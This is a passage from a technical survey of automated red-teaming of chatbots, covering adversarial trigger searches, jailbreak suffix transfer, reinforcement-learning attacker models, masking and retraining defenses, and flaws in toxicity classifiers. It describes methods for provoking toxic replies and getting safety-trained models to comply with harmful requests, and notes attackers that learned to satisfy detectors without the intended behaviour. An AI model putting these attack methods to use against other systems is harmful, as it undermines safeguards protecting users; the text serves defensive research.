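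Mehrabi and colleagues had two copies of DialoGPT, an openly available chatbot, hold 100 conversations of ten turns each. Half opened with a sentence on a neutral topic and half with a sentence from Reddit, where the topics were more sensitive. One copy played the attacker and sent an attack in the third turn. The researchers counted an attack as successful if it provoked the other copy into a toxic reply.

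They first ran the search from Wallace and colleagues, which they call UAT, to produce a six-token trigger. They then added a fluency term. The new version, UAT-LM, maximizes

Σ_y [Σ_i log P(y_i | t, y_1, …, y_(i−1)) + Σ_j log P(t_j | t_1, …, t_(j−1))]

The first part of the objective rewards a trigger that makes the toxic texts likely, and the second rewards one whose tokens form a likely sequence. The second part resembles the naturalness term in gibbs-enum, which used a separate language model. Neither part depends on the preceding conversation, so even a fluent trigger can be unrelated to it.

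In the third method, unigram trigger with selection criteria (UTSC), the search finds one-token triggers. The program gives these to the attacking copy of the chatbot along with the conversation so far, and that copy writes ten candidate messages. Offensiveness classifiers score the candidates for toxicity. UTSC-1 sends the most toxic candidate, UTSC-2 sends the least toxic one that still counts as toxic, and UTSC-3 sends the least toxic of all.

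The messages became far more natural. Their average perplexity under GPT-2 was about 10 million for UAT, 10,000 for UAT-LM and 160 for UTSC-1, compared with 39 for ordinary DialoGPT conversation. But UTSC is universal only in that its single tokens can be reused. The chatbot receives a new message in every conversation.

The extra fluency did not make the attacks less successful. Three paid workers judged each of 100 conversations per method, and they rated about 20 percent of the replies toxic for each of UAT, UAT-LM and UTSC-1. They also gave UTSC-1 the best ratings for fluency, relevance and coherence. Their agreement about toxicity was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa (read like Krippendorff's alpha) between 0.53 and 0.58. UAT-LM and UTSC-1 were the strongest attacks according to two of the automatic classifiers, and plain UAT was the strongest according to the third.

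Politeness made much more difference, according to scores from Perspective API, one of the three classifiers. The scores run from 0 to 1, and Mehrabi and colleagues counted anything above 0.5 as toxic.

| Attack | Average score of attack message | Average score of reply | Highest score of any reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| UTSC-1 | 0.61 | 0.21 | 0.93 |
| UTSC-2 | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| UTSC-3 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.64 |

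The most toxic messages drew the most toxic replies, as Xu and colleagues had found with human attackers. But no UTSC-3 message scored above 0.45 for toxicity, and at least one drew a reply that scored 0.64. A filter that blocks toxic user messages would have let that attack through. The attacks worked at least as well on neutral opening topics as on the Reddit topics.

An attacker that chooses messages with a classifier might only be finding that classifier's mistakes. Mehrabi and colleagues checked this by letting the attacker use only one classifier, Toxic-bert, and judging the replies with the other two. The attack remained about as effective. The human ratings were also close to Perspective API's.

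### Masking the words that triggered the reply

The same study proposes a defense that works while the chatbot is running and leaves its weights unchanged. It has five steps:

1. The chatbot writes a reply, and Toxic-bert checks it. If the reply passes, the chatbot sends it.
2. If the reply fails, an attribution method, which estimates how much each token contributed to a result, finds the token in the reply that did most to make Toxic-bert call it toxic.
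3. A second attribution method finds the token in the user's message that did most to make the chatbot write that toxic token.
4. The program masks the token in the user's message, and the chatbot writes a new reply.
5. Toxic-bert checks the new reply. If it is still toxic, the program masks another token and tries again.

Suppose a user writes "my useless laptop died again" and the chatbot answers "you are useless too". The second "useless" makes the reply offensive, and the first one probably prompted it. Masking "useless" in the user's message leaves a complaint about a dead laptop, which the chatbot can answer on topic.

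The defense removed every toxic reply to every attack, as measured by Toxic-bert. Masking one token was enough in all cases except about a tenth of those with UAT-LM, which needed up to three. This result is less impressive than it looks, because the program keeps masking until Toxic-bert classifies the reply as non-toxic. In a further test, GPT-2 continued 100,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text openings that often lead to toxic continuations. One round of masking cut the number of toxic continuations by 81 percent according to Toxic-bert, but by only 31 percent according to Perspective API and 23 percent according to the third classifier. Much of the improvement was therefore specific to the classifier that guided the masking.

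Mehrabi and colleagues also attacked DialoGPT by hand. They got toxic replies in 10 percent of cases, and one round of masking removed 70 percent of those.

They also tried masking the attacker's trigger tokens, which a real defender could do only if they knew the tokens. This removed 71 percent of the toxic replies to UAT and 75 percent of those to UTSC-1, but none of those to UTSC-3. Once the trigger has steered the attacking copy toward a certain message, the other words in that message can draw a toxic reply even with the trigger masked. The attribution methods do better because they try to identify whichever word caused the reply.

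A simpler defense, from Xu and colleagues, changes the subject whenever a classifier flags a reply. It also removed every reply that Toxic-bert classified as toxic. Human raters preferred the masked version for fluency and relevance, but they saw only 27 conversations per defense. Masking is also limited because some replies, like the remark about reading the menu in the first section, are offensive without containing any offensive word, so there may be no single token to trace.

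### Retraining on the triggers

Masking does not change the chatbot, so a trigger that worked once will provoke the same kind of reply next time, and the defense has to catch it again. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026) instead added triggers to the training data, though for a film-review classifier rather than a chatbot. In each round, a search finds new triggers, the program adds them to training reviews while keeping the correct labels, and the classifier trains on the result before the next search.

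After 100 rounds, accuracy on negative reviews with a trigger attached had risen from 3 to 49 percent, according to the results table, though the abstract gives the starting point as 12 percent. Accuracy on ordinary reviews rose slightly, from 82.5 to 83.9 percent. The best version was trained only on reviews with triggers. When Arockiaraj and colleagues mixed in the original reviews, accuracy under attack reached only 33 percent. Even the best version misjudged about half of the attacked reviews, and those attacks came from the same search method that had supplied the training material.

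They also made the triggers more natural by allowing only common part-of-speech patterns, such as adverb-adjective-noun, and by penalizing high perplexity. The resulting phrases cut accuracy on positive reviews from 91 to 4 percent, a larger drop than the unrestricted search achieved. But these phrases harshly criticized the film, and a person who read one at the start of a positive review might also hesitate over the label. Wallace and colleagues had banned such words, so their nonsensical triggers are clearer evidence of a fault in the classifier.

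### Transfer between models

"Universal" can mean that a trigger works on many inputs or that it works on many models. Wallace and colleagues defined it by inputs and treated transfer to other models as a separate finding. The distinction matters when repairing a chatbot because each round of retraining produces a slightly different model.

Their GPT-2 trigger also worked well on a version with 345 million weights that the search had never used. On that version, 58 percent of 100 continuations were explicitly racist, compared with 63 percent on the original. Subhash and colleagues later found that the trigger also made OPT-350M, a model from a different family, produce racist and offensive text. They had already seen triggers transfer between several models that divide text into tokens by the same method.

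The question-answering triggers transferred less evenly. Wallace and colleagues designed each one to make a model select a planted phrase as its answer, and counted a success only when the model returned exactly that phrase. Their trigger for "who" questions succeeded on 48.3 percent of questions with the model they had searched, and on 21.9, 15.4 and 4.2 percent with three others. A trigger found by searching two versions of the original model at once succeeded less often on the original (34.4 percent) but more often on the other three (28.9, 33.5 and 7.3 percent). Part of the first trigger's success therefore depended on peculiarities of the one trained network used to find it.

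By contrast, the one-word triggers that exploited shortcuts in the sentence-pair data transferred almost perfectly to a model that had not been used to find them. On pairs in which the second sentence followed from the first, they cut that model's accuracy by about 90 percentage points, slightly more than for the two models used in the search. All three models were trained on the same data, so they probably learned the same shortcuts.

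Whether triggers transfer between models became a security question once developers began training chatbots to refuse harmful requests. Attackers responded by searching for suffixes, which are token sequences designed to make such a model comply when added to the end of a request. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) tested these suffixes on 13 open models and found that they transferred inconsistently, although many people had assumed they were universal across models. A trigger that fails on other models can still be universal in the original sense, which requires only that it work on many inputs to one model. But a few successful transfers, such as those of the GPT-2 trigger, are poor grounds for expecting another.

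Later work began to explain which suffixes transfer. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, generated 10,000 suffixes on each of four open models, 100 for each of 100 harmful requests, and tried them on the other requests. Some requests were vulnerable to many suffixes, and some suffixes worked on many requests. A suffix could fail on the request it was designed for but work on others. How similar two requests were in meaning explained less than 5 percent of the variation in success.

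The model's internal activity was a better guide to which suffixes would transfer. Harmful and harmless requests produce different average patterns of activity in these models, and the difference between them, called the refusal direction, is closely tied to whether the model refuses. Suffixes that pushed the activity strongly away from refusal transferred best. Suffixes from a model with stronger safety training also worked better on a model with weaker training than the reverse. Ball and colleagues studied small models, with 1 to 13 billion weights.

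*Snare* (2026) directly tests whether old attacks still work after a repair. It compares three families of open models with versions adapted by LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Suffixes found on the original models had high success rates on those models but never worked on the adapted versions, and transfer in the other direction was almost as poor. The adaptation was itself a defense against suffix attacks, so ordinary retraining might not have the same effect. But a developer who retested only the old suffixes would have seen every attack fail, even if a new search on the adapted models could find suffixes that worked.

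## Language models that write the attacks

Trigger searches often need an extra term to keep their inputs natural, but an attacker model writes ordinary sentences without one. Perez and colleagues used Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion weights.

The chatbot and the attacker model were both Gopher, with different prompts. The chatbot's prompt was a hand-written opening text that led it to write the next turn of a conversation. The classifier was a smaller version of Gopher with 1.4 billion weights, fine-tuned on the BAD dialogues. It took the question and the reply and gave a probability r that the reply was offensive.

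### Four ways to write the questions

The simplest method, zero-shot generation, needs only a prompt. The researchers gave Gopher the heading "List of questions to ask someone" and the number 1, and let it continue the list. They cut each continuation after its first question mark and discarded any that had none. Although the prompt had not asked for provocative questions, the classifier marked 18,444 of the replies to the resulting half a million questions, or 3.7 percent, as offensive.

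The second method, stochastic few-shot generation, adds five of the zero-shot questions to the list before Gopher continues it. The program picks each question with a probability proportional to e^(r/T), where r is the classifier's score for the reply to that question and T is 0.1. A question with a score of 0.9 is about 3,000 times as likely to be picked as one with a score of 0.1. Gopher tends to continue a list with similar items, so the new questions resemble the ones that drew offensive replies.

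Supervised learning changes the attacker's weights instead of its prompt. Perez and colleagues fine-tuned Gopher on 90 percent of the zero-shot questions that had drawn offensive replies. They made only one pass through this data to keep the questions varied.

The last method, reinforcement learning, starts from the supervised attacker and rewards it for questions that draw offensive replies. The paper's formula for the reward has a stray symbol in it, but it is evidently

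R = −log(1 − r)

A reply with r = 0.5 earns 0.69, and one with r = 0.99 earns 4.6. Text without a question mark earns −3.

If reward were all that mattered, the attacker could do best by writing its most successful question every time. The training therefore includes a penalty based on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the attacker π has moved from the model it started as, π_ref:

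D_KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_x π(x) log [π(x) / π_ref(x)]

Suppose the starting model writes a particular question once in 1,000 tries. An attacker that writes only that question has a KL divergence from the starting model equal to the natural log of 1,000, or about 6.9. The training loss is α times the KL penalty plus (1 − α) times the reinforcement learning loss, and the researchers tried α values of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.3.

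### Diversity against success

The table gives the results for the four methods and for 2,598 opening questions that crowdworkers wrote for BAD. The success rate is the share of questions that drew a reply the classifier marked as offensive. Self-BLEU measures how many short word sequences a question shares with the others from the same method, so a higher value means more repetition. The last column gives the share of three-word sequences that were unique.

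| Method | Success rate (%) | Offensive questions (%) | Self-BLEU | Unique sequences (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 3.7 | 2.3 | 42.3 | 70.5 |
| Stochastic few-shot | 7.7 | 7.1 | 44.3 | 66.8 |
| Supervised | 8.7 | 9.0 | 49.8 | 61.6 |
| Reinforcement, α = 0.4 | 13.9 | 13.5 | 51.8 | 60.5 |
| Reinforcement, α = 0.35 | 27.7 | 19.5 | 79.3 | 33.3 |
| Reinforcement, α = 0.3 | 42.3 | 18.9 | 84.4 | 23.3 |
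| Crowdworkers (BAD) | 11.7 | 35.6 | 48.5 | 69.1 |

The more often the Gopher attackers succeeded, the less varied their questions were. At α = 0.3, 78 percent of the questions contained the word "invisible". Asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible often drew an offensive answer, so the attacker kept writing versions of that question.

A small change in α can have this effect because the penalty enters through an exponential. In simplified form, the training maximizes the average reward minus β times the KL divergence, where β = α/(1 − α). The attacker that does best by this measure writes each question x with a probability proportional to

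π_ref(x) e^(R(x)/β)

If the starting model is equally likely to write two questions, with average rewards of 4 and 1, the ideal attacker at α = 0.4 writes the higher-reward question 90 times as often as the other. At α = 0.3, the ratio is about 1,100.

Because of this collapse, a developer who trained the chatbot on the chatbot failures that the most successful attacker found would mostly be correcting answers to one question. The zero-shot attacker fails far more often, but its 18,444 successes cover many more subjects. Its main drawback is the computer time spent on the other 480,000 questions.

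Some methods lose less variety than others as their success rate rises. Perez and colleagues also used a smaller version of Gopher, with 7 billion weights, as the attacker. They raised its success rate from 5.4 to 13.4 percent by lowering T, which makes the few-shot examples more likely to be successful ones. Self-BLEU barely changed, so the wording of the questions stayed about as varied, but the share of questions that were themselves offensive rose from 6.8 to 36.1 percent.

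That difference affects what a test can find, because a filter on user messages can catch many offensive questions. Of the zero-shot questions, 3.7 percent succeeded, and questions that the classifier labeled inoffensive accounted for 3.1 of those 3.7 percentage points. The crowdworkers' questions succeeded 11.7 percent of the time, and inoffensive ones again accounted for 3.1 points.

### What the failures had in common

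Perez and colleagues sorted the zero-shot questions that drew offensive replies into 100 clusters by their average word embeddings. One cluster asked what the chatbot would do without rules or consequences, and the chatbot tended to go along with the premise. Others asked about its most embarrassing moment or its favorite things, and drew vulgar answers. Some friendly questions also drew offensive replies. When asked for two things it loved about the user, the chatbot said they were friendly and "aren't an idiot, unlike some humans".

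The researchers also listed the 100 noun phrases most strongly associated with offensive replies. "An idiot" came first, and the classifier marked 82.2 percent of the replies containing it as offensive. Another phrase led them to a joke about people with dyslexia that appeared 546 times in Gopher's training data. Unlike most of He and Glass's malicious replies, the joke was in the training data, so a developer could remove it before training the next model.

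Thirty-seven of the 100 phrases did not appear in BAD, which suggests that the attacker model found some failures the crowdworkers had missed. The crowdworkers had talked to different chatbots, though, which may explain some of the difference.

The same attacker can search for a different problem when given a new prompt. In one experiment, Gopher wrote a list of groups of people and 100,000 question templates with a blank for the group's name. The chatbot's rate of offensive replies varied widely from group to group, a pattern that no single reply would have revealed. It was often offensive about majority groups such as white men and favorable about Jainists and Sufi Muslims. The researchers attributed this to the chatbot's own prompt, which they thought led it to favor minority groups whose values matched the ones in the prompt.

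### Offensive replies over a whole conversation

Perez and colleagues had the attacker and the chatbot hold dialogues of up to 16 turns, because a single question cannot show how a chatbot behaves once a conversation has started to go wrong. Each model saw the dialogue so far. One version of the attacker's prompt described a user who subtly tries to provoke toxic remarks without being too toxic. Another added examples from BAD dialogues in which a chatbot had given at least seven offensive replies. The researchers generated 4,000 dialogues with each method, including a method that gave the attacker no instruction to provoke.

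With every adversarial method, the share of offensive replies tended to rise as the conversation went on. The chance of an offensive reply also rose with the number of consecutive offensive replies just before it. The researchers concluded that offensive replies lead to more offensive replies, and that a chatbot should end an offensive exchange as early as possible.

Earlier offensive replies could plausibly cause later ones, because the chatbot's own replies are part of the text it continues. But a dialogue with several offensive replies in a row probably has an unusually provocative attacker or subject, which would make the next reply more likely to be offensive anyway. An experiment that replaced an early offensive reply with a polite one, and left everything else the same, could separate the two explanations.

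Perez and colleagues did not retrain the chatbot on any of these failures. They proposed doing so with an unlikelihood loss, a form of negative training, and suggested training the attacker and the chatbot together.

### Attacks that look harmless

Harmless-looking questions are the hardest to filter out, and two studies from 2022 trained attacker models to write more of them. In *Why So Toxic?*, Si, De Cristofaro and colleagues (2022) first measured how often such questions draw toxic replies by chance. They sent two public chatbots a million posts each from the message board 4chan and from Reddit, then scored the posts and replies with Perspective API, counting scores of 0.5 or more as toxic. On the 4chan posts, 5.21 percent of all exchanges with a small version of BlenderBot consisted of a harmless post and a toxic reply. The figure was 2.68 percent for TwitterBot, a larger chatbot fine-tuned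 on tweets. On the Reddit posts, the rates were between 0.45 and 1.46 percent.

The harmless posts that drew offensive replies were often questions, and many mentioned race, gender or politics. Some were very general. A post asking what a named person "meant by this" could draw an insult, perhaps because the name was rare and gave the chatbot little context.

Si and colleagues then fine-tuned a small GPT-2 model, ToxicBuddy, on these successful posts. It wrote 3,000 new messages for each test. The success rate was again the share of all exchanges in which a harmless message drew a toxic reply. ToxicBuddy's rate was 23.47 percent against TwitterBot, almost nine times the rate for the original posts. An attacker trained on the small BlenderBot's own failures reached only 2.70 percent against that chatbot, about half the rate for the original posts. Si and colleagues suggest that this chatbot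 is so sensitive to wording that minor changes to a successful post stop it from working.

They raised the rate on TwitterBot to 32.60 percent by starting each message with a three-word opening common among the successful posts, and to 37.67 percent by training only on the clusters of posts that had drawn the most toxic replies. Both changes made the messages more alike, so diversity again fell as success rose.

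The attacker trained on TwitterBot's failures also worked against three chatbots that were not used in its training. The table compares its messages with those people wrote for BAD.

| Chatbot | ToxicBuddy (%) | Best enhanced version (%) | BAD messages (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot, 360 million weights | 3.27 | 4.03 | 2.01 |
| BlenderBot, 2.7 billion weights | 6.67 | 10.57 | 3.50 |
| DialoGPT | 8.27 | 10.70 | 1.69 |

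The comparison favors ToxicBuddy because the measure doesn't count a toxic message as a success even if it draws an unsafe reply, and the BAD messages were much more toxic on average. The results also depend on the classifier. One designed for dialogue marked only 3.70 percent of DialoGPT's replies to ToxicBuddy as unsafe.

In *Constructing Highly Inductive Contexts for Dialogue Safety through Controllable Reverse Generation*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned DialoGPT on messages and replies from BAD to work backward from a reply to a message that could prompt it, as the Reverse Dialogue Generator does. Starting from varied bad replies should produce varied messages, which gives the attacker some protection against collapse.

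They measured each message's success by sampling ten replies to it and calculating the share that either Perspective API or a classifier trained on BAD labeled unsafe. More toxic messages usually scored higher, but the subject also mattered. Threats drew more unsafe replies than insults did, although the insults were more toxic.

To get messages that were less toxic but more effective, Zhang and colleagues adjusted the probability of each token as the model wrote. They started from the reverse model's probability, P(c | r), where c is the message and r now stands for the bad reply. One adjustment divides this by the probability under a second reverse model, trained only on toxic messages, which makes toxic words less likely. The other divides it by P(c), the probability of the message under an ordinary language model. By Bayes' rule, the higher the ratio of P(c | r) to P(c), the more likely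 the message is to produce the reply. Dividing by P(c) also favors unusual messages, and the text became less fluent. With both adjustments, average toxicity fell from 0.44 to 0.37 and average success rose from 0.63 to 0.72, while perplexity rose from 26 to 43.

The larger product of this work is BAD+, a set of 122,692 messages. Zhang and colleagues first selected 14,302 messages from BAD that drew unsafe replies at least half the time from each of three chatbots: Blender, DialoGPT and Plato2. The reverse model then used the chatbots' replies to write three new messages for each selected message. Of these 42,906 new messages, 22,069 passed the same test. Further rounds focused on subjects with few examples. Starting from replies to medical messages raised the share of medical messages in the output from 0.3 to 5 percent, and adding the subject's name to the input raised it to 19 percent.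 Each of the 12 subjects ended up with more than 3,000 messages.

BAD+ has average success rates of 0.80 on Blender, 0.78 on DialoGPT and 0.83 on Plato2. These figures mostly reflect the filter, because Zhang and colleagues chose the messages for their success on the same three chatbots. BAD+ is also more toxic on average than the selected BAD messages (0.57 compared with 0.47), so the full collection is not a set of harmless-looking attacks. Its main advantages for repair, which a later section examines, are its size and its coverage of rare subjects.

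Zhang and colleagues also compared their method, reverse generation, with direct generation, in which the attacker writes messages without starting from a reply. For each method, they took the 100 noun phrases in its messages that were most closely tied to unsafe replies. Of these, 53 from reverse generation were not among BAD's, compared with 16 from direct generation.

### Keeping the attacker from repeating itself

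The methods of Perez and colleagues need the chatbot's reply to every question in a large pool before they can learn which questions work. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization*, used the replies so far to choose the next question. Their program starts with a pool of messages from people or a language model, tries a random sample, and fits a Gaussian process to the results. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that predicts the score of an untried message from the scores of similar ones and estimates how uncertain each prediction is.

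The program looks for a message u that maximizes

f(u) − λ · Self-BLEU({u} ∪ T⁺)

where f(u) is the offensiveness of the chatbot's reply, on a scale from −1 to 1 with offensive replies above 0, and T⁺ is the set of messages that have already succeeded. A message that repeats their wording loses points. The program can calculate this loss exactly without asking the chatbot anything, so it only has to predict f.

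The program then ranks messages by expected improvement, the average amount by which a message beats a reference value, counting any shortfall as zero. Suppose the reference is 0 and two messages both have a predicted value of −0.1. If the first prediction is certain, that message's expected improvement is 0. If the second message has an even chance of scoring 0.5 or −0.7, its expected improvement is 0.25, so the program tries it first. This rule leads the search toward kinds of messages whose predicted scores are uncertain.

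Lee and colleagues also changed the reference value against which each candidate is compared. Ordinary Bayesian optimization uses the best result so far, which would drive the search toward ever more extreme replies. Their version counts every offensive reply as 0 when it sets the reference, so one very offensive reply does not raise it.

A second version also replaces words in the chosen message. It uses one Gaussian process to choose a message and another to choose the edit. With a limit of 20,000 queries and a pool of a million machine-written messages, this version found more than three times as many failures in a BlenderBot with 3 billion weights as the baseline methods did, and the failures were more varied. The search can still only choose messages from the pool or change a few of their words.

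Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, kept reinforcement learning but changed the reward. They give two reasons for the collapse. Training reinforces the first few successful questions until the attacker writes little else, and nothing in the reward encourages it to look for new ones. A stronger KL penalty preserves variety, but it also keeps the attacker close to a starting model that may be bad at attacking. Their attacker maximizes the average of

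R(y) − β D_KL(π ‖ π_ref) − λ_E log π(x) + Σ_i λ_i B_i(x)

Here x is the attacker's message and y is the reply. The first two terms are the usual reward and KL penalty. The third, an entropy bonus, is larger for messages that the attacker is unlikely to write, so it discourages the attacker from settling on a few. That isn't enough, because an attacker can choose at random among a few dozen questions it has already used. The last term therefore rewards novelty. One part of it falls as a message shares more word sequences with the attacker's earlier messages in training, and the other falls as the message gets closer to them in meaning, measured by sentence embeddings. Each new question about being invisible would get a smaller reward than the one before, until some other question got a larger one.

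Hong and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model as the attacker. In one task, it added a few words to the start of a film review so that another copy of GPT-2 would continue it with toxic text. The new attacker succeeded about as often as one trained with the ordinary reward, and its messages were much more varied. In tests on models that follow instructions, including Dolly-7B, its attacks were both more successful and more varied. It also drew toxic replies from a LLaMA2 model that had been extensively trained to avoid them. Diversity and success therefore do not always conflict, since an attacker that keeps exploring may also find better attacks.

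Another variant in the same study rewarded varied replies from the chatbot instead of varied messages, and it did not solve the problem. The result for novelty rewards is also limited because Hong and colleagues measured diversity by word overlap and distance between embeddings, the same two properties they had rewarded. An attacker can score well on both while relying on one underlying weakness. *DiveR-CT* (2024) reports that rewards for meanings that are new compared with the attacker's history help at first but work less well as training continues.

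*Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) varies the attacks by giving the attacker different goals. Each goal has an instruction and a set of criteria. The instruction goes into the attacker's prompt along with an example attack, and the criteria become a reward specific to that goal. In a harmless example, the goal is to make a model urge the user to exercise every day, and an attack earns the reward only if the reply does so. A single question can't earn the highest reward for every goal, because a reply that meets one goal's criteria will usually fail another's. The attacker can still repeat itself within a goal, so multi-step training has it make a series of attempts instead of one.

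### Attackers from 2025 and 2026

Recent attackers mostly test whether a model will help with harmful requests, and insults are one category among many. In *AutoRed*, Diao, Mou and colleagues (2025) wanted to avoid starting from an existing list of such requests, because rewrites tend to stay close to the originals. They gave the attacker, Mistral-Large, a description of a person, such as an engineer or a pharmacist, and had it write a request from that person's point of view.

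Six small models replied to a first batch of requests, and each request got a score from 0 to 6, one point for every model that gave a harmful reply. A verifier was then trained to predict this score from the request alone, so that later requests did not need replies from all six models. The attacker rewrote requests with low scores, but few improved enough. In the first round of a test with 50,000 requests that had scored 0, 618 rewritten versions scored 5 or 6.

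Diao and colleagues grouped 820 requests with a predicted score of 6 into a set called AutoRed-Hard and tested it on eight larger models that they had not used for the selection. The attack success rate, the share of requests that drew a reply the Llama Guard 2 classifier considered harmful, was 81.83 percent on GPT-4o and 43.54 percent on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. ReNeLLM, an earlier method that rewrites existing requests, reached 74.91 and 9.65 percent. Four sets written by people stayed below 8 percent on every model, but they had not gone through the same selection for difficulty, so the gap does not show that people write worse attacks. Selection on small models did find attacks that work on much larger ones.

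The requests were also more varied than those from five other automated methods, with an average distance between embeddings of 0.83, compared with 0.67 for ReNeLLM. Many worked because their harmful purpose was hidden in a technical question. When Diao and colleagues asked GPT-4o only to judge whether each request might lead to an unsafe reply, it flagged 70.24 percent of the requests in AutoRed-Hard. It gave harmful replies to 81.83 percent, so at least half of the requests were ones it could flag as risky but still answered harmfully.

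Fine-tuning Llama 3 8B on 2,000 of the easier AutoRed requests paired with refusals, along with 7,000 general instructions, cut its rate of harmful replies on AutoRed-Hard from 70.37 to 0.37 percent. The rate fell less on ReNeLLM's attacks, which were not in the training data, from 44.55 to 19.35 percent. It rose slightly on attacks from another method, CodeChameleon, from 2.56 to 3.66 percent.

AutoRed needs an attacker with weak safety training, since a stricter model would refuse to write the requests. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) started with Qwen3-8B, a safety-trained model with 8 billion weights, and used reinforcement learning to turn it into an attacker that could handle new goals described in plain language. For each goal, a larger model writes specific examples, ways to disguise the request, and a rubric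 for judging replies. The attacker receives the goal with one example and one disguise, and writes an attack. The reward is 1 if another language model judges that the target's reply meets the rubric, 0 if the attack fails, and −0.2 if the attacker's output is badly formatted.

The average attack success rate across the goals used in training rose from 33.89 percent for the untrained Qwen3-8B to 85 percent after training. On goals kept out of training, the untrained model reached 20.87 percent, the same trained attacker 29.35 percent, and another version 37.8 percent. A language model with a rubric judged attacks on the training goals, while detectors from garak, an open-source testing toolkit, judged attacks on the new goals, mainly by checking for fixed patterns in the text. The smaller gain on new goals may therefore reflect stricter or narrower judging as well as the change of goals.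 On some of the new goals, neither model ever succeeded because the generated prompts had drifted away from what the detector checked for.

Training on many goals did not make the attacks more varied. Successful attacks from the untrained model were slightly more diverse on average than those from the best trained attackers. When Padmakumar and colleagues added a reward for diversity, some runs produced attackers that were both more varied and more successful on new goals, but others collapsed and produced very poor attackers. In early experiments with a single goal and a garak detector as the reward, the attacker had more often learned to satisfy the detector without producing the intended behavior. The researchers left for future work whether the successful attacks are useful for training a model to resist them.

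## Deciding which replies count as offensive

Some of Padmakumar and colleagues' attackers fooled their detectors, which shows how much the loop depends on its judge. The judge picks the replies that the correction step trains against. It often also supplies the attacker's reward and measures whether the repair worked. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, for example, an attack is effective if the judge model marks the reply as unsafe. An error in the judge can therefore distort the search, the training and the final test.

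### Lists, classifiers and written criteria

The simplest way to judge a reply is to compare it with a list of target sentences. A match shows exactly why the reply is bad, but the list misses every paraphrase. *Atoxia* (2024) uses the same idea to train an attacker model. The reward is the probability that the tested model gives to a chosen toxic answer, so the training needs no classifier. A list of banned words covers more replies, but Xu and colleagues point out that some listed words are harmless in context and that a chatbot can write an offensive reply using only permitted words.

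An offensiveness classifier learns from labeled examples, and developers choose a threshold score, often 0.5, above which a reply counts as offensive. It can score half a million replies with little effort, but it covers only the kinds of harm in its training labels.

The third option is to have a language model judge replies against written criteria. Developers can change what counts as offensive by rewriting the criteria, without collecting new labels. However, this takes more computation, and the model's classification can depend on details of wording. Llama Guard falls between the second and third options, since it is a language model fine-tuned to classify unsafe text.

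Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, object to relying on a ready-made classifier. If such a classifier can already identify the failures, developers could use it to filter the training data or the chatbot's replies, and red-teaming would add little. They propose sampling the tested model's output, having people label it, and training a classifier on those labels before any attack begins.

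### Why the judge needs the preceding dialogue

Whether a reply is offensive can depend on the dialogue before it. If a user writes that everyone from the next town is a thief and should be driven out, a chatbot that answers "yes, I agree" endorses the hatred. The same reply would be harmless if the user had written that rain is a good excuse to stay in. A judge that sees only the reply must treat both cases alike, so it either misses the first or wrongly flags the second. The dialogue can also show that a reply that looks offensive alone is harmless. For example, "Just kill it" is reasonable advice to someone whose program has frozen.

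Si and colleagues scored each message and each reply separately with Perspective API, so their counts probably leave out most replies that are offensive only in context. Perez and colleagues found that Perspective API and similar classifiers that ignored the dialogue history were inaccurate, though they give no figure. They used their own classifier, which reads the history and was trained on the BAD dataset.

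They chose it because it had a higher F1 on BAD, which they report as 87.5 percent, compared with 80.8 percent for the classifier from Xu and colleagues. Its accuracy was slightly lower, at 84.5 percent compared with 85.1 percent.

The F1 of 87.5 percent cannot be the classifier's F1 for offensive utterances. The classifier misclassified 15.5 of every 100 utterances. F1 equals 2TP / (2TP + errors), where TP is the number of correctly flagged utterances, so TP would have to be about 54 per 100. But only 36 to 40 of every 100 utterances in BAD are offensive. The figure would make sense as the F1 for safe utterances. In that case, the F1 for offensive ones was about 80 percent, and the new classifier was no better than the old one.

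Reading the conversation history also biased the classifier against whoever spoke first. It learned this bias from BAD, where the human attacker always speaks first and the human turns are 3.5 times as likely to be offensive as the chatbot's. The classifier initially flagged 3.5 times as many of the attacker's questions as it did the chatbot's replies. When Perez and colleagues put "Hello" before each question, which moved the question to the second turn, the number of flagged questions fell by a factor of 3.5.

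### How rare failures fill the training data with mistakes

Offensive text is much rarer in most chatbot tests than in BAD, which affects how much developers can trust a flag. Suppose 3 percent of 10,000 replies are truly offensive. The classifier catches 90 percent of these (its recall) and wrongly flags 5 percent of the harmless replies (its false-positive rate). The second column shows the same classifier after a repair has cut the share of replies that are truly offensive to 0.5 percent.

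| | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive replies | 300 | 50 |
| Offensive replies flagged | 270 | 45 |
| Harmless replies flagged | 485 | 498 |
| Share of flagged replies that are offensive | 36% | 8% |

Before the repair, 485 of the 755 flagged replies are harmless, and negative training would make those less likely too. Replies that a classifier flags by mistake often share a feature, such as a mention of religion, illness or violence in the news. Penalizing them would teach the chatbot to avoid the whole subject, which is a form of over-refusal.

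The problem gets worse as the loop makes offensive replies rarer. In the second round, more than nine in ten flagged replies would be inoffensive. The measured rate of offensive replies would have fallen only from 7.6 to 5.4 percent, although the true rate had fallen by five sixths.

The classifier flagged 3.7 percent of the replies in the zero-shot test by Perez and colleagues, so its false-positive rate there cannot have been much higher. But even a rate of 2 percent would mean that more than half of the 18,444 flagged replies were harmless. Perez and colleagues advise treating flagged replies as candidates for other classifiers or people to check when a classifier gives many false positives.

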